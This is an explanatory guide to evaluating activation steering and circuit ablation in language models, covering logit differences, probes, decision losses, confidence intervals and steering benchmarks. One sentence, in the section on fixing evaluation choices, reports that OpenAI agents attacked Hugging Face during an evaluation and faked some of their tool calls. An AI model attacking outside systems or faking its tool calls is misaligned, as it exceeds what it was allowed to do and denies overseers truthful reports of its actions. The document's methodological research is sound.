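# How to evaluate activation steering and circuit ablation in language models

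## Steering, ablation and the three things that can be scored

Activation steering and circuit ablation change how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. Steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Ablation removes some of the parts that compute those numbers. Researchers use both techniques to test explanations of how a model works. If a part carries out a task, for example, removing it should make the model worse at that task. They also use both to control models, for example to make a chatbot flatter its users less. Both uses require choosing which vector to add or which part to remove, and that choice usually rests on an estimate of what happens inside the model. An evaluation therefore has to score the estimate, the edit and the choice separately, because a good score on one does not show that the others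 are good.

### From text to logits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers through the stream, which does no processing itself. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Activations are all the numbers that a model computes during a run, including the residual stream.

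Most layers have two parts, a group of attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads operate in parallel, and each takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the residual stream at another. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is therefore e^d times as probable.

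### The indirect-object task

Given the prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", a model should predict "Bob" as the next word, because Alice is the one giving. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and called it indirect object identification. They studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons: the model gets some prompts right and some wrong, the correct answer is a single token, and an experimenter can vary the names, places and objects at will.

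The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the wrong one. Here are invented numbers for the Alice and Bob prompt, before and after an experimenter removes one attention head.

| | Logit for "Bob" | Logit for "Alice" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 14.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| One head removed | 12.8 | 10.3 | 2.5 |

The removal lowers the logit difference by 1.0, so "Bob" goes from about 33 times as probable as "Alice" to about 12 times. The model still gets the answer right, so a count of correct answers would show no effect, which is one reason to prefer the logit difference. The difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the model's general tendency to put a person's name after "gave a book to".

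The logit difference does not show whether some third word scored higher than both names. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. The model ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability of the correct name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Since the weights are the same, the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% must come from the prompts or the scoring rule.

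### Removing a head or a circuit

Ablating a head means replacing its output with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. This is fairly clean because the residual stream is a sum and the head's output is one term in it. The experimenter replaces that term and runs the later layers on the new sum.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect-object task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use that signal to direct attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. An experimenter can remove the circuit to see whether the model fails at the task, or remove everything else to see how much of its performance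 remains. The faithfulness measure is based on the second test. An ablation mask lists the components that a single intervention removes.

An ablation measures what the model loses after other parts have compensated, which can be far less than the removed part was contributing. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this copying took over. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this to an OR gate, where either input is enough. They add that the replacement is usually partial. In one study, the backup components restored about 70% of what the model had lost.

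### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w·h, often with a constant added. Training sets the weights w using labelled examples.

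Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers. Positive reviews average (4, 5) and negative reviews average (1, 1). The mean difference is (3, 4), which can be used as the weights of a probe. A new review with activations (2, 1) then scores 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. The midpoint of the two averages scores 19.5, so a probe with its threshold there classifies the review as negative.

Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three positive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is four out of six. Adding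 1 to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but accuracy at the same threshold drops to three out of six because the probe then classifies every example as positive.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC because no single threshold works for probes whose scores lie on different scales, or for data unlike the training data. However, AUROC does not show whether a particular threshold will work in use.

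### Steering along a direction

Steering changes the activations at a chosen layer by

h′ = h + a·v

where h is the original vector, v is the steering vector and a is the steering strength. The later layers then run on h′ as usual. A negative a pushes the model the other way.

The most common choice for v is the mean difference. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computes it from hundreds of contrasting pairs, to average out noise, and adds it at every token position after the prompt. The older method it builds on used a single pair of prompts and added the vector only at the first position. Researchers can also use the weights of a trained probe as v, or optimise v directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes an example of direct optimisation from 2022, in which Subramani and colleagues started from random vectors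 and adjusted them by gradient descent until adding them made the model generate a target sentence.

These recipes can produce similar directions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) computed a sentiment direction for GPT-2 small in several ways and compared the results by cosine similarity, where 100% means the same direction. In the first layer, the mean difference and the probe weights had a similarity of 99.1%. The mean difference and a direction trained for its effect on the output had a similarity of 86.9%. Although the probe weights and the mean difference were nearly identical, the probe weights classified words from web text with 89% accuracy and the mean difference with 80%, measured against labels from GPT-4.

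Steering strengths from different papers are seldom comparable, because the size of the push depends on the vector's length as well as on a. Bajwa and Poesio rescale each vector so that a strength of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead gives every vector length 1 and multiplies the push by the length of h.

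In the two-number example, adding half of (3, 4) to the activations (2, 1) gives (3.5, 3). The probe's score rises from 10 to 22.5, and the probe now classes the review as positive. The score would rise in any model, because adding a vector always raises the score of a probe that points the same way. Only the model's output can show whether it now writes more positively. Tigges and colleagues checked the output of GPT-2 small. They gave it the opening of a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became steadily more hostile and stayed more or less coherent.

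Ablation also works on a single direction. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (u·h)u

removes whatever part of h lies along u and leaves the rest alone. In the example u is (0.6, 0.8), and (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which the probe scores at exactly zero. (Some experimenters put the average value along u back in, rather than zero.) When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in a model that was classifying film reviews, 76% of its above-chance accuracy disappeared. For a model that starts at 90% on a two-way choice, a loss of that size would mean ending near 60%. Ablating the direction at the commas alone accounted for nearly half the damage, a sign that the model was storing a summary of the sentiment there.

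### Three questions about one intervention

An estimator is anything that turns measurements of a model into a prediction, such as a probe or a regression that predicts how much removing a given set of heads will reduce the logit difference. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a framework for testing whether such estimates lead to good interventions, separates the estimator, the rule that uses its output to pick an action, and the action itself. This separation leads to three different comparisons.

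To score how well an estimate matches the model, the evaluator compares predictions with measurements on cases the estimator has not seen. The result is the prediction error. For a probe, the equivalent score is accuracy or AUROC.

Evaluators need to compare the edited model with the unedited one to see whether the intervention changes the behaviour as intended and what else it changes. A fall in the logit difference is an effect on the task. For side effects, Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering shifts the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences unrelated to the concept.

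To judge whether the chosen intervention was the best one available, the evaluator needs a list of the options and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad each outcome is. The action loss is the loss of the option that someone chose with the estimator's help. It shows whether the choice was good only when compared with the losses of the other options, including the no-op, which leaves the model unchanged.

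A hypothetical example shows how the answers can differ. A researcher wants to lower Bob's logit advantage over Alice by 2.0 and can remove head X, remove head Y or do nothing. The loss is the distance between the actual drop and 2.0, plus a measure of damage to unrelated text, and the researcher will accept damage of up to 0.5. The estimator predicts only the drop in the logit difference.

| Option | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Damage elsewhere | Loss |
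|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove head X | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Remove head Y | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No-op | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The researcher removes head X because its predicted drop exactly matches the target. Every prediction is correct, and the edit has its intended effect within the limit on damage. Removing head X is still the wrong choice, because it gives twice the loss of removing head Y. The loss also depends on something the estimator doesn't predict.

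An inaccurate estimator can also lead to a good choice by chance. Suppose another estimator predicts drops of 3.0 for head X and 2.5 for head Y. Both predictions are far from the true values, but Y's is closest to the target, so the researcher picks Y, which is the better choice.

Real experiments show similar splits. On GPT-2 small, Erramilli found that predicting an ablation's average effect more accurately did not reliably lead to a better choice of ablation, though this is a single-author preprint covering one small model and one task. Sadeghi and Becker independently tested three larger models on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. In all six combinations, the direction with the best AUROC was not the one that steered best. Bajwa and Poesio tested three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression gave the better detector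 and the mean difference gave the better steering vector, but the reverse was true for sycophancy.

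## Fixing the decision, the loss and the comparison before measuring

Researchers evaluating an intervention must choose prompts, a score and a method for finding the parts to edit, and these choices can change the conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings from published tools. Just under half produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers responsible for the task. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement named early layers, and the next most common named late layers. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, but even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about the layers. The study has a single author and covers one model and one task, but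 it shows that an experimenter who picked settings after seeing the results could have argued for either early or late layers. The first step in an evaluation is therefore to write the settings down.

### The five choices

ObserverBench asks the experimenter to fix five things in advance:

- The target is the quantity that the estimator has to predict, such as a mask's average effect.
- The information is what the estimator may read, and who could tamper with it.
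- The allowed actions are the edits that an estimate can lead to.
- The decision rule turns estimates into an action, and the loss scores that action.
- The operating conditions include the prompts and any limits on measurements or edits.

Here are the decision, loss and comparison for two tasks. The steering task adapts Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiment and adds a no-op. The ablation task is Erramilli's main test on GPT-2 small, where the aim is to lower the logit difference by exactly 1.0.

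| Choice | Steering task | Ablation task |
|---|---|---|
| Target | How much each direction changes a measure of sentiment | A mask's average drop in the logit difference, or its average distance from a drop of 1.0 |
| Information | Labelled reviews and the activations at their last token, at one layer | Measured effects of 160 masks on 192 training prompts |
| Allowed actions | One of a family of directions, at the strength that gives a fixed side effect, or the no-op | One of 30 new masks or the no-op, in each of 48 pools |
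| Decision rule and loss | Pick the direction with the largest estimated effect; the loss is minus its effect on new reviews | Pick the mask with the predicted drop closest to 1.0, or with the lowest predicted loss; the loss is the average distance from 1.0 on new prompts |
| Operating conditions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yelp reviews, no chat template | GPT-2 small, 512 new prompts from eight templates and 32 name pairs |

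In both tasks the experimenter controls everything the estimator reads, which may not be true of a deployed monitor. Erramilli added the question about tampering because OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 and faked some of their tool calls.

### What may differ between the arms

Every estimator in a comparison should use the same actions, decision rule, loss and test cases. Otherwise a lower loss could come from easier prompts or a better list of actions. In the ablation task, both estimators learn from the same measurements and represent a mask with the same 92 numbers: a constant, one number for each of 13 heads and one for each of the 78 pairs of heads. One learns to predict the average drop and the other the loss, so any gap between their results comes from that difference.

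The estimate and the action are harder to separate in steering, because researchers often use the same vector as both the probe and the edit. Swapping the vector then changes both. Erramilli's rule for such cases is to attribute the score to the estimate and action as a pair.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the text and token positions that supplied the activations for their steering vectors. They kept the models, the recipes for building vectors, the search over layers and strengths, and the scoring fixed. Averaged over three models, steering succeeded 48% of the time with activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, but only 20% of the time with activations averaged over an answer that already showed it. The source of the activations must therefore explain the gap.

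Every action set should include the no-op (making no edit), because a ranking of edits can't show whether any of them is better than leaving the model alone. In the ablation task, the no-op's loss is known without measurement. It is exactly 1.0, because removing no heads leaves the logit difference unchanged. An earlier version of Erramilli's experiment included only masks that removed between four and nine heads, and removing none would have given a lower loss than the best estimator's choices.

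For steering, the no-op is a strength of zero. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* includes zero among its strengths and reports the share of prompts on which steering moves the logit difference the wrong way. A zero-strength run can also catch software problems. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses one to check for drift between the copy of the model used for steering and the system that produced the original responses.

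### Baselines from outside interpretability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want the comparison to include ordinary alternatives, scored on the same measures, because the best interpretability method may still do worse than a well-written prompt or some light fine-tuning.

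In the ablation task, for example, someone who only wanted to lower Bob's advantage over Alice by 1.0 could subtract 1.0 from Bob's logit just before the output word is selected. That would make the loss zero on every prompt without using an estimator. So although the task is useful for comparing estimators, a low loss on it is not evidence that ablation is a good way to control a model.

Orgad and colleagues judge a piece of work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action. For edits to a model, they add three criteria to the comparison with ordinary baselines:

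- Faithfulness, which they use more broadly than the circuit measure of the same name, means that editing the parts an explanation names changes the behaviour as predicted.
- Generalisation means that the finding holds for other random seeds, inputs, architectures and model sizes without a new search.
- Specificity means that the named part explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do, and that editing it leaves unrelated abilities intact.

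An experimenter can account for generalisation by listing other models and prompts in the operating conditions, and for specificity by adding a penalty for side effects to the loss. Erramilli's ablation loss has no such penalty, so a good score on it doesn't show that the edit was specific.

This position paper argues for the criteria but does not test whether work that meets them is more useful. Orgad and colleagues also discuss the view that interpretability should be free to follow curiosity, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They accept this view and do not ask every study to lead to an action.

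### Checking that the unedited model can do the task

An ablation can only damage an ability that the model has. If GPT-2 small already confuses Alice and Bob on some template, a change in its logits there is weak evidence of how it identifies the right name. The experimenter should therefore set a minimum accuracy for the unedited model, overall and for each group of prompts, and check that the model meets it before looking at any edits.

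Erramilli's earlier GPT-2 experiment failed this check. The plan required the model to prefer the right name on 90% of prompts overall and 75% for the worst template, but it did so on only 86.7% and 57.8%. Erramilli kept all the data, reported the failure and ran a new experiment on the standard templates, where the model scored 97.7% overall and at least 95.3% on every template.

A second study, on Qwen2.5-7B, used a copying task. Each prompt lists three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats "B", so the model should continue with "blue". The plan required the model to prefer the right word to the other two on 95% of prompts. The model did so on only 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped the run before looking at any attention or ablation results.

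The successor used new prompts without lowering the threshold, and it defined in advance which prompts would count. The main conditions were that the unedited model preferred the right word and gave it at least two thirds of the combined probability of the right word and the two wrong ones. Of 3,072 prompts, 85% qualified.

This repair is legitimate because the rule didn't depend on how the ablations turned out, but it narrows the result. On unfiltered prompts, the right word was the model's first choice from its whole vocabulary only 24.45% of the time. The study therefore shows which heads help Qwen prefer a planted word to two named alternatives on prompts where that preference is already clear, but not how removing those heads would change text the model writes freely. The filter also leaves out prompts with a narrow margin, where a small effect could change the preferred word.

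### Separate data for fitting, choosing and testing

An estimator can do well on its training prompts by fitting details that don't generalize. In the first GPT-2 experiment, Erramilli divided 64 names into four banks of 16. One bank supplied prompts for computing the average head outputs used in the ablations, and the other three supplied the training, validation and test prompts. An estimator therefore could not do well on the test prompts by learning quirks of the training names.

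The interventions also need separate training and test sets. Thirteen heads can form 8,192 masks, and an estimator is useful mainly because it can predict the effects of masks that nobody has measured. Testing it on masks from the training set would reward it for memorizing their effects. Erramilli fitted the estimators on 160 masks and used them to choose among 320 others.

Choosing the best setting also requires data separate from the final test data. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, all with a true success rate of 50%, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 59%. Testing that combination again on new prompts removes this upward bias.

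Ye and colleagues report the best score over all layers and strengths on the same questions they used to choose the layer and strength, so their main success rates partly reflect luck in that choice. They present these scores as each source's potential, and they repeat the comparison in an appendix with separate validation and test questions. Sadeghi and Becker computed directions on one set of examples, chose the best direction on a second and tested it on a third. They counted it as an improvement only if it beat the mean difference by at least 10% on the third set, with an interval that excluded zero.

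### Scoring one fixed choice

The score must also match the decision the estimator was allowed to make. In the first GPT-2 experiment, an estimator had to pick one mask for each pool and target, and that mask applied to every test prompt. An audit found that an earlier version of the score had allowed a different mask for each prompt, chosen with knowledge of the outcomes.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the aim is a drop of 1.0, and two masks have these effects:

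| | Drop on prompt 1 | Drop on prompt 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Mask B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best mask for each prompt, chosen afterwards | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Either mask has a loss of 1.0 when applied to both prompts. The faulty score could give a loss of zero to a policy that requires knowing the answers in advance. Erramilli corrected the score before opening the validation or test outcomes, and left the prompts, masks, estimators and predictions unchanged. Choosing a different edit for each prompt can be a reasonable task, but the estimator must then use only information available before the edit.

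### Intervals and the unit to resample

A difference in average loss needs a confidence interval, because other test prompts would have given a somewhat different number. The paired bootstrap is a common way to compute one. For each prompt, the experimenter subtracts one arm's loss from the other's, then draws a random sample of these differences, with replacement and as large as the original set, and averages it. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Pairing usually makes the interval narrower, because both arms are tested on the same prompts and much of the variation in prompt difficulty cancels out.

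The bootstrap gives misleading results if it treats related prompts as independent. Suppose an experimenter builds 16 prompts from four name pairs, with four prompts per pair. A new estimator has a lower loss than the old one by 0.5 on every Alice and Bob prompt, 0.3 on every prompt from a second pair and 0.2 on every prompt from a third, but its loss is 0.2 higher on every prompt from the fourth. The average reduction is 0.2.

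Resampling the 16 prompts one at a time gives an interval of about 0.07 to 0.32, which looks like a reliable gain. But the prompts within a pair always agree, so the experiment really has only four observations. Resampling whole pairs gives about −0.08 to 0.43, which includes zero. (Four pairs are too few for a trustworthy interval in any case.)

Differences this large can occur in real data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors, which measure how uncertain an average is, with and without an adjustment for related questions. The adjustment made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results are within each group of related questions. Paraphrases of the same question are also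 related, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions.

The right unit to resample depends on what the result should generalise to. In the main ablation test, Erramilli resampled both the 32 name pairs and the 48 pools of masks, because new names and new masks could each change the outcome. The eight templates stayed fixed, so the interval does not cover prompts with different wording. In a separate experiment on 12 small models, Erramilli resampled the models, because the claim was about what would happen if someone trained another model.

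### Private seals and preregistration

These choices protect against hindsight only if the experimenter makes them before seeing the results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration as posting a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a public platform before the experiments begin. The researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures.

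Erramilli instead recorded the plans for the copying task in a private commit, a saved version of the files in the experimenter's own repository. The paper describes this as "not an independent preregistration". Such a record can keep an honest researcher to the plan, but outsiders have to trust the researcher's account of when it was made. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has the same limitation. It publishes a hash of its plan, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is edited. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan matches the version that was hashed, but not to establish when the researchers wrote it.

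Researchers who worry about being scooped can have a third party record the date of their plan without publishing it immediately. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that the Open Science Framework lets them keep a plan private for up to four years, and that AsPredicted lets them do so indefinitely.

Even an independent time stamp would not make every choice in a plan neutral. For the main GPT-2 test, Erramilli chose a target drop of 1.0 because it was the only target in a pilot at which the loss-trained estimator seemed to beat both the mean-effect estimator and the no-op. Erramilli disclosed this and tested the choice on new prompts and masks, so the result is still evidence about that target, though it is weaker evidence about targets in general.

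## Measuring whether steering changes the intended behaviour

After fixing the prompts, the directions and the decision rule, an experimenter has three common ways to measure how far steering moved the behaviour. The experimenter can compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, check how probable a prepared text has become, or let the model write freely and have a judge rate the answer. These measures can disagree about the same vector, and a vector can raise one of them without changing the behaviour the experimenter cares about.

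### Answer options, free answers and prepared texts

Suppose steering is meant to make a chatbot more corrigible, which means more willing to let people change it. One test is a multiple-choice question about whether the chatbot authorises a change to its programming, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The score is how much steering raises the probability of A, or the logit difference between A and B. The test needs only one run per question, and nobody has to interpret the answer. But users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two given replies.

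Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, tested a mean-difference vector for corrigibility on Llama 2 7B Chat. When they asked the steered model whether it would authorise a more formal tone and listed two options, it picked A. When they removed the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is only one example, but it shows why gains on multiple-choice questions should also be checked in free text.

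A judge's rating of free answers is the closest of the three to ordinary use. The judge can be a person, but is often another language model with a written scoring guide. The rating covers only the words the steered model happened to produce. Pres and colleagues also steered towards myopia, a preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later. Their prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended partway through a sentence about which one the speaker would prefer. The steered model continued with "latter option", which a judge would count as a failure. Yet the model had given "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each, so another random draw could easily have produced the myopic answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words. Sampling several answers per prompt would reveal some of this change.

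Pres and colleagues proposed measuring how steering changes the likelihood of prepared texts. For each prompt, they had GPT-4 write one continuation that shows the behaviour and one that shows the opposite. They compared the log-likelihood of each continuation (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it) with and without steering. They focused on the continuations where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the behaviour, since steering has little to add on the others.

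They also reported the two kinds of text separately. On the hardest quarter of the texts, the myopia vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of myopic continuations by 0.02 and of farsighted ones by 0.05. The gap between them widened, so steering would look successful on a single difference score, even though the model had become less likely to write either kind. The weakness of this measure is that the model may never write anything like GPT-4's texts, with or without steering.

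Pres and colleagues set out four requirements for evaluations of steering:

- The test should take place in open-ended generation, in contexts like those where people will use the model.
- It should take account of the probabilities behind the words, as well as the words themselves.
- It should allow comparisons between different behaviours.
- It should compare the steered model with an informative baseline, above all the same model without steering.

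Their own method meets the first requirement only loosely, because it puts prepared texts into a chat format and never lets the model write.

### Which words count

The result can depend on which words are included in the calculation, even when the question and the vector stay the same. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Google's Gemma-2-9B-it play a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The steering vector was the mean difference between the pleasure prompts and the pain prompts. They added it at layer 15 with strengths from −200 to 200.

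They then measured the model's preference for "2" in two ways. The share of "2" in the combined probability of "2" and "3" had a correlation of 0.938 with the steering strength, but the probability of "2" among all tokens in the vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.198. Depending on which number they saw, a reader would conclude that the vector controls the choice or that it hardly matters.

Invented numbers show how the two can separate:

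| | Probability of "2" | Probability of "3" | All other tokens | Share of "2" among the two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| With steering | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90% |

The share rises from 50% to 90% while the model becomes much less likely to answer "2". Bianco and Shiller prefer the share because it isolates the decision between the two digits. It is a reasonable measure for studying how the model compares them, but a poor guide to what the model will say. Reporting the total probability of the allowed answers alongside the share would show when the model has become less likely to answer the question at all.

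A correlation also does not measure the size of the effect. The average logit difference between "2" and "3" was 1.25 without steering, 2.19 at strength 200 and −0.31 at strength −200, which correspond to shares of about 78%, 90% and 42%. The difference barely changed between strengths −2 and 2. At layer 13, adding the vector at full strength moved the choice the opposite way. These results come from one model and one family of prompts.

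### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

Multiple-choice tests have another weakness when researchers use the same answer format to build the vector and to score its effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. The researchers built their vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. A vector from "taboo" to "expected" might therefore represent the idea of expected behaviour, or it might just push the model towards saying "C". Both would produce the same score with the original lettering.

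To separate them, Gao and colleagues kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and gave the letters new meanings. If A now means normal, B means expected and C means taboo, the vector should steer the model towards B if it carries the meaning, or towards C if it carries the letter, even though C now stands for the opposite of what the experimenter wanted.

The results below are averages over three pairs of labels and four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each number is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the target answer and the answer the vector points away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

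| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Movement towards the original letter | Movement towards the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

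With every new lettering, the vectors moved the model further towards the old letter than towards the intended label, and in the last two rows they moved it away from the intended label. The movement towards the old letter appeared in at least 93.8% of test pairs under every lettering, so a few odd prompts can't explain it.

In a larger test, Gao and colleagues also reordered the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect weakened but mostly carried over to the matching symbol, so a vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3. In all four models, the effect followed the symbol more closely than the row.

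Where the experimenter reads the activations seems to matter a great deal. Gao and colleagues originally read them just before the answer, after the model had seen the lettered options. When they instead read them at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the movement towards the old letter fell by 98%. They also split the original vectors into two parts. The part along the directions to which the letters' logits are most sensitive held only 15.4% of the vectors' squared length but kept 96.3% of the movement towards the old letter.

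The problem does not affect every model and task. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the symbol in the larger test. It did so again on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence implies another, while the other three models followed the letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average result favoured the meaning under all five new assignments of letters to labels. An experimenter therefore has to run the check for each model and task, which requires new prompts but no new vector.

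Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama 2 chat models, and had three language models judge 918 free-text answers. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector scored −0.48 on multiple choice, yet it made the free-text answers more sycophantic. Multiple choice therefore overstated the refusal vector's effect and understated the sycophancy vector's. The judges' scores are fairly trustworthy here because they correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180 answers.

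### AxBench and its scoring

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on long free-form answers. The benchmark has two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to recognise texts that contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, the method has to make the model work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions.

Wu and colleagues used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Each label is an automatically generated description of one direction. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers that contain the concept, and the model under test wrote the ones that don't. The detection test added harder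 negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense.

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues drew 10 general instructions per concept. A language model judged each answer by giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

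The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 1 and 2 is 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. If steering is meant to make the model talk about a bridge, a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores the same as nonsense about bridges.

With these ratings, an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The mean-difference vector averaged 0.239, so at least 76% of its answers must have received a zero on at least one rating. The overall score does not show which rating was zero, so an evaluator should also publish the three ratings separately.

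| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, average of four layers | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Autoencoder direction | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.191 |
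| Autoencoder direction with the best AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.186 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.108 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations, and Wu and colleagues class it with the fine-tuning methods. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector for both detection and steering. For the prompting row, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and Wu and colleagues put it before the instruction.

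Prompting had the highest average steering score. LoReFT roughly matched it on the 2B model, but prompting's lead was much larger on the 9B model. The mean difference, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were the best detectors, with no significant difference between them, but the probe was among the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder directions by their AUROC greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

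AxBench meets some of the requirements that Pres and colleagues set out. It uses open-ended answers, scores every concept on the same scale and compares steering with strong alternatives. But it doesn't measure the likelihoods the model assigns to text, and its main results leave out the unsteered model. The study of answer letters by Gao and colleagues meets more of the requirements because it uses likelihoods, open-ended answers and comparisons with the unsteered model, but its multiple-choice and open-ended results are on different scales.

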